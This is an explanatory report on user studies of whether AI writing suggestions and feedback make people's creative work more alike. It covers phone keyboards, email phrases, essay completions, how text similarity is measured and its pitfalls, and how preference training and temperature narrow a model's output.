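# Do AI suggestions and feedback make creative work more alike? The evidence from user studies

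## Individual originality, collective diversity and how studies measure them

Many people now write stories, essays and advertising copy with help from an AI assistant. These assistants mostly run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict which words come next. A few such models serve very large numbers of people, so researchers ask whether short stories that different people write with the same assistant are more alike than stories written without one. Before large language models came into wide use, researchers were already testing versions of this question on smartphone keyboards that suggest the next word. They typically recruit a few dozen to a few hundred people, give some of them AI help and compare the results.

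Work can become more creative without becoming more varied, so this report treats the two separately. *Individual originality* is how new or unusual people judge a single piece to be. *Collective diversity* is how much pieces by different people differ from one another, and *homogenisation* is a fall in collective diversity compared with work that people make without the AI help in question. A writer's *sense of authorship* is their feeling that the work is their own.

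A story can seem original to its reader and still resemble many others that the reader never sees. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied 293 writers, some of whom could ask the language model GPT-4 for opening ideas. Writers who could get up to five ideas received novelty ratings about 8% higher than unaided writers did, but the stories in the AI groups resembled one another more. Each rater read only six stories, so none could notice a pattern across the whole pool. Writers rated their own stories much the same with AI ideas as without.

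In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) measured how varied ideas were both within each person's list and across people. In their small experiment, 33 participants listed ideas with ChatGPT and with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards bearing cryptic prompts for artists. Different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT than with the cards, but each person's own list was about as varied and slightly longer. Participants claimed 48% of the responsibility for their ideas with ChatGPT, compared with 64% with the cards. The researchers' explanation for the difference in variety is that people can look over their own list and add something different, but can't see everyone else's.

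*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the newest study in which ratings and diversity moved in opposite directions. The researchers split writing into planning, drafting, reviewing and revising, and had a different contributor do each step. Raters found the stories produced entirely by AI agents more creative than those produced entirely by people, but the AI stories differed less from one another. This compares AI with people, so it doesn't settle how AI help affects a person's writing. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports no homogenisation in student essays, even though they contained detectable AI text.

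How much writers feel a text is theirs is a separate question from how original or diverse it is. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote with and without AI suggestions. With suggestions, felt ownership was 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale, while quality ratings stayed broadly similar. Genre could explain some of that drop, since the unaided task was an email and the aided ones were a proposal and a cover letter. When the suggestions imitated a sample of the writer's own prose, writers felt more ownership (by about 0.43 points) and also used more of the AI's text. *Adoption*, the share of the finished text that comes from the AI's output, is therefore a poor proxy for felt ownership. Writers interviewed for *From Use to Oversight* (2026) tied ownership to having their own ideas in the text, having done the writing, and being proud of it. By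 the first of those criteria, a person could own a text that was largely worded by AI.

### Forms of help

*Suggestions* are text, ideas or images that the AI offers for use in the work. They range in size from the next word on a phone keyboard to a complete draft. Completions, which finish a sentence or add another, and ideas, such as a three-line plot, fall in between. *Feedback* consists of comments or judgements on work the person has already made, and the person has to act on them. Lee and colleagues (2024) make similar distinctions in *A Design Space for Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants*. They separate text for direct insertion from material for reference only, and both from analysis of what the user has written.

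If a writer accepts a plot from the AI but writes every sentence, counting words will show almost no adoption. Psychologists call the tendency to stay close to the first idea or draft one sees *anchoring*. Doshi and Hauser found some anchoring in stories by writers with access to AI ideas, which were about 5% more similar to such ideas than unaided stories were. A related term from research on designers is *design fixation*. Designers may stick to features of the examples in front of them and so explore fewer alternatives.

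Timing is a separate matter from size. An *automatic suggestion* appears without the person asking, like the grey text that some editors show after the cursor. A *suggestion on request* waits for a key press, a button or a typed instruction. In the essay experiment of Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, pressing the TAB key brought up five possible continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or reject. (The instructions asked for at least five requests per essay, so "on request" in a laboratory is not always quite voluntary.)

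To ask for help, writers have to stop, work out what is wrong and put it into words. In *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) consider this especially hard in fiction, where writers often don't yet know what they want. Automatic help removes that work but may come at the wrong moment. Existing systems offer it after every keystroke, after a certain amount of editing or, like the story-writing tool that Yoshida and colleagues built, after a pause in typing. A writer who pauses may be stuck, but may also be thinking, in which case the system's idea arrives before the writer's own. Feedback can also be either requested or automatic, so a reader can't tell from a study's label for the kind of help whether the writer asked for it.

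### Two meanings of "standard output"

People who worry about homogenisation often say that AI pulls work towards a standard output. The phrase covers two different things.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Assistants usually pick with some randomness, but their answers still cluster around the likely ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) documents this clustering with a collection of 26,000 open-ended questions from real users. A single model repeatedly gave similar answers to the same question, and answers from different models were also strikingly similar, so switching to another assistant may restore less variety than users hope.

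*Preference training*, which further trains a language model on human judgements of which answers are better, probably adds to this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises research which found that judges tend to favour answers to which the model already gave a high probability before this training, even when the answers are equally correct. Training on these judgements rewards conventional text, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias. The narrowing has exceptions, though. In some cases in the same paper, a model's answers were more varied than the texts it was supposed to match.

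A rubric, or list of marking criteria, sets the other standard output. FeedbackWriter, the system in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), takes each rubric item in turn, finds the relevant sentences in a student's essay, checks whether they satisfy the item and drafts a comment to help the student satisfy it. Teaching staff can use, edit or discard the draft. If all the students follow the comments, their essays will cover the same points, which is partly what the teacher wants. Bonuses can also push writers towards a rubric. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) paid some writers bonuses for meeting a rubric and others for standing out from their peers.

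Two essays can meet every item on a rubric and share hardly a phrase, and FeedbackWriter's designers listed acceptable alternatives so that valid but different answers would pass. When writers converge on likely text, the similarity should therefore show up in phrases and content, but when they converge on a rubric, it may show up only in how their essays are organised. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) examines this second kind of similarity by measuring how much essays vary on six structural dimensions, and whether that variation differs between human, AI and AI-augmented writing.

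### Measuring how alike texts are

To compare texts by content, researchers usually turn each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (often several hundred) designed so that texts with similar meaning or style get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* treats each list as an arrow in space and measures how closely two arrows point the same way. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. To calculate it, one multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by the product of the arrows' lengths. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96.

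That handles two texts. For a group, Padmakumar and He took each essay's average similarity to all the other essays on its topic:

score of text d = (sum of the similarities between d and every other text in the group) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of texts in the group. The group's score is the mean of these scores, and a higher mean indicates lower collective diversity.

In an invented example, three people each write a story without AI, and three others each write one with it. Raters who don't know which stories were written with AI score every story for novelty.

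| Invented example | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of A and B | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of A and C | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Similarity of B and C | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Score of A | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| Score of B | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Score of C | 0.45 | 0.575 |
| Group mean | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Average novelty rating | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Story A's score without AI is (0.30 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.35, and the other scores are calculated the same way. With AI, average novelty rises from 4.0 to 4.4 and mean similarity rises from 0.40 to 0.55. An editor who wants one story should be pleased with the AI group, but an editor filling an anthology might not be, because the stories are more alike.

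Doshi and Hauser used a variant of average pairwise similarity, comparing each story with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group. This tends to give higher numbers because, if every embedding has length 1, the variant equals the average pairwise similarity divided by the length of the averaged embedding, which is at most 1. Two equally varied collections may therefore score 0.8 in one study and 0.5 in another.

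Other measures use only the wording of the texts. An *n-gram* is a sequence of n words, and one common measure divides the number of different n-grams in a collection by the total number. For example, the invented sentences "the door opened slowly" and "the door closed slowly" contain eight words, five of them different, for a ratio of 0.63. They contain six word pairs, again five different, for a ratio of 0.83. The ratio depends heavily on n. In the unaided essays of Padmakumar and He, it was 0.119 for single words and 0.973 for four-word sequences. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends adding a compression ratio, which works because a computer can shrink a repetitive file more than a varied one. None of these measures can detect that two writers have told the same plot in different words. Embeddings might detect it, but they blend meaning with style, and nobody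 can tell from a score which of the two it reflects.

Most studies use human raters to measure individual originality, and the wording of the question affects the ratings. Doshi and Hauser combined ratings of novelty, originality and rarity, and asked about usefulness separately. Li and colleagues asked raters to judge creativity, which is a broader concept, and good prose may well raise those ratings. Raters are much less reliable on collective diversity because people tend to confuse the quality of a set of texts with its variety, as earlier research cited in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found. Studies therefore commonly use people to rate originality and software to measure diversity. The two measures have no common scale, so no calculation can show whether a rise of 0.4 in novelty is worth a rise of 0.15 in cosine similarity.

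### What can mislead

Text length is the most serious confound in measuring similarity with embeddings. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, truncated 20,000 Reddit comments at different lengths. With embeddings from DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare texts, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words, even though the commenters and topics stayed the same. With mpnet, a model trained to compare sentences, it hardly changed. Length can have this effect because average pairwise similarity in a large group is almost exactly the squared magnitude of the group's average embedding. Anything that shifts all the embeddings in a common direction therefore raises average similarity, and in some models longer text does this.

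Measures based on word counts can also mislead, because longer texts have more room to repeat common words. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, full news articles averaging 452 words looked more repetitive than human-written summaries averaging 52. The difference probably reflects length rather than originality.

What counts as a high similarity score also depends on the embedding model. In Liu and Shu's data, random pairs of Reddit comments had an average similarity of 0.92, 0.52 or 0.11, depending on which of three models embedded them. A score of 0.6 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how unrelated texts score. There is no standard choice, so researchers could pick one that favors their conclusion. Jo and Raghavan guarded against this by naming eleven measures in advance and looking for agreement among them.

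Centring, a popular correction to embedding-based measures of similarity, can reverse a study's result. It subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding and rescales the result to length 1. Liu and Shu tested it on the stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, using three embedding models. Under all three, the AI-assisted stories were more alike than the unassisted ones until centring was applied, which made them appear less alike. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the average, so little of them remained after the subtraction, and rescaling magnified the differences between these remainders.

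Topic can also affect how similar texts appear. Two essays about school uniforms will resemble each other more than either resembles an essay about screen time, regardless of who helped write them, so Padmakumar and He compared only essays on the same topic. On Reddit, Liu and Shu found that comments from different discussions became more alike around major political events, while comments within the same discussion did not. The measured similarity rose because people were discussing the same news, not because their writing styles had converged.

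The last problem is that similarity scores within a group depend on one another, since every pair contributes to two of them. In the invented example without AI, if only story C had been different, so that AC became 0.60 and BC became 0.70, A's score would have risen from 0.35 to 0.45 and B's from 0.40 to 0.50, though neither story changed. An ordinary t-test, the usual check on whether two averages differ by more than chance, treats the scores as independent and so understates the uncertainty. Jo and Raghavan instead recalculated the result leaving out one participant at a time, a method called the jackknife, and used the variation between those results to estimate the margin of error. Padmakumar and He used ordinary t-tests for their similarity scores, which is a reason to read borderline results of that kind with some caution.

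### Why studies need random assignment and a group without AI

Stories by people who choose to use AI may be alike for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, inexperienced writers might use it more often and also write more conventional plots. Randomly assigning access to AI addresses this problem by making experience, talent and taste roughly equal across the groups, if the groups are large enough. Such an experiment estimates the effect of offering help, which can differ from the effect of using it when some people decline the offer. In Doshi and Hauser's study, about 88% of the writers with access asked for at least one idea, so nearly everyone who was offered help used it.

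The group without AI is the baseline. In the invented example, 0.55 is evidence of homogenisation only because the unaided stories scored 0.40. Comparing the same website before and after ChatGPT arrived is a weak substitute, because other things change too. Using the DeBERTa measure, Liu and Shu found a clear jump in similarity after November 2022 among answers on Unix & Linux, a technical help site. But the answers had also grown from 95 to 110 words on average, and when the researchers replaced each answer with a random one of about the same length, the jump remained and was slightly larger.

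A study's result also depends on what the comparison group uses instead of AI. Anderson and colleagues gave participants the card deck in the other condition, so they found that ChatGPT homogenises more than the cards do. Their result doesn't establish how either compares with working without an aid.

Random assignment doesn't remove differences that the AI creates. The AI-assisted stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment were 10–17% longer than the unaided ones, and a gap like that can inflate similarity scores. To check, Liu and Shu held length constant when measuring similarity with DeBERTa, the model with the highest baseline similarity. The AI-assisted stories were still more alike, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (p = 0.06). Length probably doesn't explain the original finding, though this result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

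## Predictive keyboards and phrase suggestions, 2018–2022

Phone keyboards usually show three suggested words in a strip above the keys. For years researchers judged these suggestions almost entirely by whether people typed faster and made fewer mistakes. The standard test was transcription, in which participants copy given sentences. *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (Quinn and Zhai, 2016) used it to compare showing suggestions always, never, or only above a probability threshold. *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019) gave a transcription task to 37,370 volunteers, who averaged 36.2 words per minute. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presented Google's phrase completion for Gmail as a way to reduce repetitive typing.

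Transcription tests can't show whether suggestions change what people write, because the researcher chooses the text in advance. Arnold (2020) points out in a Harvard dissertation, *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content*, that every text-entry study at the leading human–computer interaction conference in 2019 still used transcription. Efficiency is still studied in its own right, as in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026), which weighs the keystrokes that suggestions save against the attention it takes to read them.

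In a 2016 experiment, which Arnold retells in the dissertation, twenty students wrote restaurant reviews with two versions of a keyboard. Both offered the same next words, but one also previewed the five words that would follow each of them. Students typed at about the same speed with both versions. With the previews, though, the keyboard was offering 63% of the words in the reviews when the students entered them, compared with 51% without. Measuring speed alone would have missed this difference. Nobody wrote without suggestions, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of single-word suggestions by themselves.

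### Positive suggestions and positive reviews

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, asked whether a positive or negative slant in suggestions carries over into what people write. They first checked whether an ordinary system has such a slant. Online reviews lean positive (restaurants on Yelp averaged 3.59 stars out of 5), so the researchers trained their language model on equal numbers of reviews at each star rating. The suggested phrases still leaned positive. At the beginnings of sentences, crowd workers judged the suggested phrase more positive than the reviewer's original words in 164 of 263 cases. Single-word suggestions had no clear slant.

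In the main experiment, 38 people each wrote four restaurant reviews on their own mobile devices. They chose the restaurants in advance, two where they'd had above-average experiences and two where they'd had below-average ones. The keyboard suggested phrases that leaned positive for half of the reviews and negative for the other half. The software generated 400 candidate phrases and swapped the most likely ones for more positive or negative alternatives. A replacement had to be at least 36% as probable as the phrase it replaced, because people in pilot tests ignored phrases that seemed irrelevant. The researchers called the phrases "shortcuts" so that participants wouldn't read them as instructions.

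Raters then scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. Reviews averaged 1.22 with positive-leaning phrases and 0.98 with negative-leaning ones (p = 0.0007). That gap is about 77% of the difference associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating of the restaurant. Negative content didn't differ significantly, but the "negative" phrases were still slightly positive on average, so the experiment didn't test truly negative suggestions. The star ratings people gave after writing also didn't shift significantly more in one condition than in the other.

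Making every review a little more positive doesn't necessarily make the reviews more alike, because they can still differ from one another as much as before. The spread of positive content was similar in the two conditions, with standard deviations of 0.67 and 0.61. Some participants did notice a loss of character in their own reviews. One commented that the suggestions "definitely make my writing more generic, but I don't mind that." Participants also commented more favourably on the positive-leaning phrases, which suggests that users' preferences are a poor safeguard against a system's slant.

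### The caption experiment

Two years later the same researchers added a comparison with no suggestions. For *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), 109 people each captioned 12 photographs on a touchscreen keyboard, producing 1,308 captions. Each person wrote four captions with three suggested words always visible, four with no suggestions, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the model's confidence score passed a threshold, set to hide them about half the time. The researchers asked for specific and accurate captions and promised a 50-cent bonus for the best, so participants had a reason to include detail.

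The suggestions came from a small neural network trained on captions of similar photographs. It had no access to the photograph in front of the writer, so after the words "a man" it would offer the same three continuations for a surfer as for a commuter on a railway platform.

The main measure was the number of *predictable* words, meaning those that the keyboard would include in its three suggestions before the writer typed the first letter. Words that it would suggest only after a letter or two counted as unpredictable. For example, if the suggestions after "a" are "man", "woman" and "group", then "man" is predictable and "surfer" is not. The researchers applied this test to every finished caption, including those written with the suggestions switched off, so the three conditions were comparable.

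| Average per caption (95% interval) | Never visible | Only when confident | Always visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable words | 7.93 (7.54–8.34) | 7.53 (7.17–7.90) | 8.31 (7.85–8.79) |
| Unpredictable words | 6.69 (6.14–7.29) | 5.83 (5.37–6.34) | 5.55 (5.03–6.12) |
| Length in words | 14.62 (13.77–15.54) | 13.36 (12.65–14.13) | 13.86 (13.08–14.74) |

Many of these intervals overlap, but everyone wrote under all three conditions, so the differences between conditions are estimated more precisely than the averages. Captions were more predictable with suggestions always visible than with none, mainly because they had 1.14 fewer unpredictable words (interval 0.68 to 1.60). They were also 0.75 words shorter (0.17 to 1.34). They had 0.38 more predictable words, but that interval runs from −0.02 to 0.77, so there may have been no increase.

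Hiding the low-confidence suggestions, about half of the total, lowered the number of predictable words by 0.78 compared with always showing them (interval 0.32 to 1.24). It didn't clearly increase the number of unpredictable words, which rose by 0.28 (−0.14 to 0.69) and stayed 0.86 below the level without suggestions (0.46 to 1.27). About three quarters of the loss of unpredictable words therefore remained, which is discouraging for designers who hope to protect people's wording by showing suggestions less often.

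Participants liked the suggestions anyway. They picked the most helpful keyboard for each of three goals: accuracy, specificity and speed. The always-visible version received 206 votes, the confident-only version 101 and the version without suggestions 20. So at most 20 of the 109 writers chose the version without suggestions for specificity, even though participants used the most unexpected words with it. They had some good reasons to prefer suggestions, which made typing less effortful, faster for most people and less prone to typos.

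The effect may differ in size on ordinary phones, and Arnold and colleagues explicitly don't claim that commercial keyboards have effects of this kind and degree. Their model was trained on captions, so its suggestions fit the task unusually well, and the keyboard had no autocorrect, which may have made tapping a suggestion more attractive. The researchers also refined their analysis after seeing the first results, although they report that the original analysis showed clear effects on content.

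### Skipping and substitution

Saving effort can't fully explain why people wrote shorter captions with suggestions, since the keyboard without suggestions required the most typing and produced the longest captions. Arnold and colleagues proposed two mechanisms after seeing the data and labelled both as conjecture.

The first is *skipping*, in which a writer accepts a suggested word and leaves out the word that would have come before it. For example, someone plans to end a caption with "on a green tennis court". If the keyboard suggests "tennis" just before they type "green", they may tap it and write "on a tennis court" instead. The caption is still accurate, but it no longer mentions the court's colour.

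The second is *substitution*, in which a writer about to type "hitter" or "baseball player" sees "man" among the suggestions and chooses it instead. The caption still mentions the person but no longer gives his role.

Skipping a word makes the caption one word shorter, whether that word was predictable or unpredictable. Replacing an unpredictable word with a predictable one changes the count of each type but not the caption's length. Together, these mechanisms could produce the pattern for always-visible suggestions, in which captions have clearly fewer unpredictable words, are somewhat shorter and have almost the same number of predictable words.

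To see how often skipping could happen, the researchers searched the 436 captions written without suggestions for places where the keyboard would have offered the word after next. They found 488, with at least one in 69% of the captions. About 41% of the words that could have been skipped were themselves predictable. The unpredictable words most often at risk of being skipped included "red", "white" and "small". In a further exploratory analysis, captions written with always-visible suggestions had about 0.3 fewer adjectives each. These results fit the skipping account, but the 488 places are opportunities to skip a word, and nobody observed a writer doing so.

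A rough calculation can compare how often writers skipped words with how often they substituted them. If writers skipped predictable and unpredictable words in the same 41 to 59 proportion, the 0.76 words missing from the average caption would consist of about 0.31 predictable and 0.45 unpredictable words. Substitution would then account for the other 0.69 or so unpredictable words lost per caption, so skipping and substitution would be about equally common.

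The results for the confident-only keyboard fit this explanation less well. Hiding suggestions cut the opportunities for skipping from 488 to 228, so captions should have been longer than with always-visible suggestions. Instead, they were about half a word shorter, though the interval for the difference (−1.10 to 0.10) includes zero. This may be because a suggestion that appears suddenly attracts more attention than one in a strip that is always full, a possibility the researchers raised when planning the study. The experiment didn't track where people looked, so this remains a guess.

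Popular accounts make the effect look larger than it was. *Predictive text systems change what we write*, a news article from Harvard's engineering school, compares two captions. A writer with suggestions wrote "A train pulling into a quaint train station", while a writer without them mentioned an old brown train and a baby blue building. The second caption is eight words longer, but the average difference in the experiment was less than one word. The research paper presents both captions as examples of high and low predictability rather than as typical products of the two keyboards.

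### Predictability and similarity

The caption experiment compared each text with a model's suggestions, not with other people's texts, and the two comparisons can give different results. Three people might all call a kite "neon", a word the model never suggests. Their captions would then be alike even though each contains an unpredictable word. Captions made only of suggested words can also differ from one another, because people can choose different suggestions.

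There is good reason to expect that the suggestions made captions more alike. Everyone in the experiment received suggestions from the same model, so writers who used its top three words instead of their own were drawing on a smaller, shared vocabulary. About 36 people captioned each photograph under each condition, so the researchers could have tested this directly, but they didn't report how similar the captions were. In the dissertation, Arnold lists the effect of suggestions on linguistic diversity as an open question and notes that suggestions favour a "standard" kind of English.

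### Stock phrases in emails

*The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) came closer to comparing the wording of whole groups. In the study, 156 people each wrote four short emails, with zero, one, three or six suggestions at a time. The suggestions were up to four words long and appeared after a quarter-second pause in typing. They came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which the researchers had trained further on emails from the energy company Enron.

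Showing more suggestions at once led people to use more of the model's text, up to a point. People took 14.7 words per email from the suggestions when they saw one at a time, 21.5 when they saw three and 19.7 when they saw six. The emails averaged about 46 words, so roughly a third of the text came from suggestions when people saw one, and somewhat under half when they saw three or six. Non-native speakers of English took more words from the suggestions than native speakers did (21.4 against 14.5). The suggestions didn't save time overall, as emails took 196 seconds on average without them and 247 seconds with six. People evidently wanted something other than speed, and 22% of them mentioned inspiration when asked what they liked.

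The researchers also compared four-word sequences in emails written with and without suggestions. In a birthday message, sequences from "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common with suggestions, while sequences containing "lovely", such as "have a lovely day", were 14 times as common without. In an email confirming a job interview with a candidate after a phone call, sequences from "let me know if you have any questions" were 3 to 10 times as common with suggestions, while references to the call, such as "we just spoke on", were 10 to 12 times as common without. With suggestions, writers seem to have replaced a detail specific to the situation with a sentence that would suit almost any business email.

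This suggests that wording became more alike, because the same stock phrases turned up in different people's emails. But the researchers picked out the sequences with the largest ratios, ran no significance test on them and described them as specific to the study. "Have a lovely day" is also a cliché, so some of the change may have been from one cliché to another. Without a measure of how similar whole emails were, it is unclear whether the emails became less varied overall.

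Longer lists give people more phrases to choose from, but people favoured those at the top. With six suggestions, they selected the first 5.8% of the time it appeared and the fifth and sixth only 1.6% of the time. The software ranked suggestions by likelihood and did nothing to make them more varied, so the phrases people chose most often were the ones the model rated most probable. A few participants asked for suggestions that differed in meaning and not just in wording.

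### Suggestion lists and continuous text on phones

By 2022 researchers were testing phone interfaces that offered much longer pieces of text. In *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022) had 18 people write birthday greetings and short holiday stories in three ways. In the first, people typed without suggestions. In the second, the interface offered three continuations of eight to twelve words each, again from GPT-2. In the third, the model added one word per second until the writer stopped it to make changes.

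Both kinds of help made texts longer, at about 340 characters compared with 260 for plain typing. In the caption experiment, suggestions had made the writing shorter. Lehmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the suggestions and the type of text. A single suggested word can lead a writer to leave out an adjective, whereas a ten-word continuation is likely to add material the writer wouldn't have typed.

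People felt least like the author when they wrote with continuous text, even though they pressed the most keys. On a five-point scale, the median rating for authorship was 5 for plain typing, 4 for the suggestion list and 3 for continuous text. People pressed an average of 171 keys per text with the list, 325 with plain typing and 341 with continuous text. Much of the work with continuous text was deletion. People pressed backspace 188 times, compared with 40 for the list. Choosing a phrase apparently preserved more of the sense of authorship than repairing text they hadn't chosen.

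Participants said that both kinds of help influenced their wording, but the researchers didn't measure whether different people's texts became more alike, and 18 people would have provided little data for doing so. Unlike the caption writers, most participants preferred to write without help. For the birthday greeting, 14 of the 18 chose plain typing over either AI method, mostly because it made personal details easier to include or gave them more control. Some of their dissatisfaction was with GPT-2 itself, which sometimes made unusable suggestions and was weaker than the models behind later autocomplete tools.

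## Essay completions and preference-trained models, 2023

Padmakumar and He compared whole texts by different people, which the phone experiments had not done. They also gave their writers language models much stronger than GPT-2. GPT-3 was a *base model*, which had only learned to continue text, and InstructGPT was a version of it that had also gone through preference training. Comparing the two could show whether any fluent suggestions make essays more alike, or only those from a preference-trained model.

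### The essay experiment

Padmakumar and He hired 38 writers through the freelance marketplace Upwork. All were native English speakers in the United States with experience of writing or copy-editing. They wrote argumentative essays of about 300 words on ten questions from a New York Times series for students, such as whether schools should teach mindfulness. In each session, a writer produced three essays on different questions: one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, in random order. Each writer completed one to three sessions, which gave ten essays per question under each condition, or 300 in all.

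Writers using either model asked for suggestions about nine times per essay on average, more than the required five, and accepted one about 70% of the time. Neither figure differed significantly between the models, so how much writers used the models can't explain a difference in the essays.

The researchers measured similarity with *Rouge-L* and *BertScore*. Rouge-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. BertScore uses embeddings to match each word in one text with the closest word in the other. Because two people can make the same argument in different words, the researchers also had a language model summarise each essay as a list of about seven key points. Software then grouped key points with similar wording and counted each group once.

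| Average or share | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per essay | 376 | 381 | 368 |
| Characters that came from the model | none | 36% | 32% |
| Similarity of essays (Rouge-L) | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.162 |
| Similarity of essays (BertScore) | 0.604 | 0.613 | 0.632 |
| Similarity of key points (Rouge-L) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Different five-word sequences, as a share of all | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.977 |
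| Distinct key points, as a share of all | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.877 |

The InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than the unaided ones on every similarity measure. The increase was modest, about 8% on Rouge-L. The share of key points that duplicated another one roughly doubled, from 6% to 12%, though the exact figures depend on how alike two points must be to count as duplicates. Some repeated phrases came straight from the essay questions, such as "selfish to pursue risky sports", which appeared 11 times in the InstructGPT essays. The duplicated key points suggest that the arguments converged too, which is more worrying than repeating the question.

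GPT-3 had no significant overall effect on how similar the essays were. Essays written with it were slightly more alike than those written without it on all three measures in the table, so it could have had an effect too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

The t-tests on similarity scores have the weakness described earlier, but the researchers used a sounder test for the key points. They shuffled the essays between conditions 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. Essays written with InstructGPT had fewer distinct key points than those in either other condition, and the test showed that both differences were unlikely to be due to chance. Length is also an unlikely explanation, since the InstructGPT essays were the shortest. The researchers rated ten essays from each condition for relevance, grammar and depth and saw no clear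 differences, but nobody rated originality.

### Where the similarity came from

InstructGPT could have made the essays more alike by supplying similar text, or by changing what people wrote themselves. The software had logged every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate these two effects. They attributed each word to the writer or the model, depending on which had entered most of its characters, and each key point to whichever had written most of the sentence it matched best.

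In the text that people typed themselves, five-word sequences repeated about as often as in unaided essays, whichever model they used. The extra repetition was in the text from InstructGPT. Key points from InstructGPT were also more alike than those from GPT-3, while the writers' own points were about equally alike with either model. The comparison of key points is weaker evidence because it has no unaided baseline. The writers' own points are only some of the points in an AI-assisted essay, and the researchers didn't think it fair to compare them with complete unaided essays.

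The five continuations InstructGPT offered at each request were also more similar to one another than GPT-3's, with an average Rouge-L similarity of 0.20 compared with 0.11.

### How preference training can narrow a model's answers

In preference training, a model typically produces several answers to the same request and people choose the better one. Developers turn many such choices into scores, then adjust the model so that answers with high scores become more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the result follows a simple rule:

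new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example, a model completes the sentence "The most important thing students learn at school is …". The multipliers in the third column reflect that judges somewhat prefer the more familiar endings.

| Next word | Before | Multiplier | After preference training | After, at temperature 2 |
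|---|---|---|---|---|
| teamwork | 40% | 4 | 64% | 45% |
| discipline | 30% | 2 | 24% | 28% |
| curiosity | 20% | 1 | 8% | 16% |
| patience | 10% | 1 | 4% | 11% |

For "teamwork", 0.40 × 4 is 1.6. The four products add up to 2.5, so the probability of "teamwork" after this training is 1.6 ÷ 2.5, or 64%. The chance that two writers who each receive one suggestion get the same word rises from 30% (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) before the training to 48% afterwards. Halving β squares the multipliers, which raises the probability of "teamwork" to 81%.

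If the judges had liked all four words equally, the multipliers would have been equal and nothing would have changed. The narrowing in this example depends on the judges favouring words that were already likely, which is the bias towards familiar text described earlier.

InstructGPT had also gone through *instruction tuning*, in which a model learns from example requests and answers, so the essay experiment can't show which kind of training narrowed the model's suggestions. Jiang, who led *Artificial Hivemind*, told the education journalist Jill Barshay that sameness comes from alignment, the stage that makes a model helpful and safe, because it favours consensus answers and penalises unconventional ones. Alignment usually includes both kinds of training.

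In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. They asked 100 open-ended questions 50 times each. After instruction tuning alone, a model's answers to most questions had an average similarity above 0.7. Preference training raised it only slightly.

Fortier and colleagues then tried to put new ideas into a base model by adding examples to its instruction tuning. One example was a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. When they asked the model for a metaphor about time, it never used the sandwich and chose a river in 48% of its answers. They needed five to seven copies of the example to change this. They conclude that models learn their most common answers from the original text collection, and that later training reveals and strengthens those answers. On this account, preference training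 amplifies the sameness, but removing that training wouldn't eliminate it.

### Temperature

*Temperature* controls how randomly the software picks each word from the model's probabilities, without retraining the model. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 ÷ temperature and rescales the results. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the most likely words, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Padmakumar and He used 0.9 for both models, so a difference in temperature can't explain why only InstructGPT made essays more alike.

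In the invented example, a temperature of 2 almost restores the original probabilities. The same setting is riskier with a real vocabulary, which contains thousands of words that would make no sense in the sentence. Suppose 1% of the probability is spread evenly over 1,000 such words. At temperature 2 their combined share rises to 64%, so most picks would be nonsense unless the software excluded the unlikely words first.

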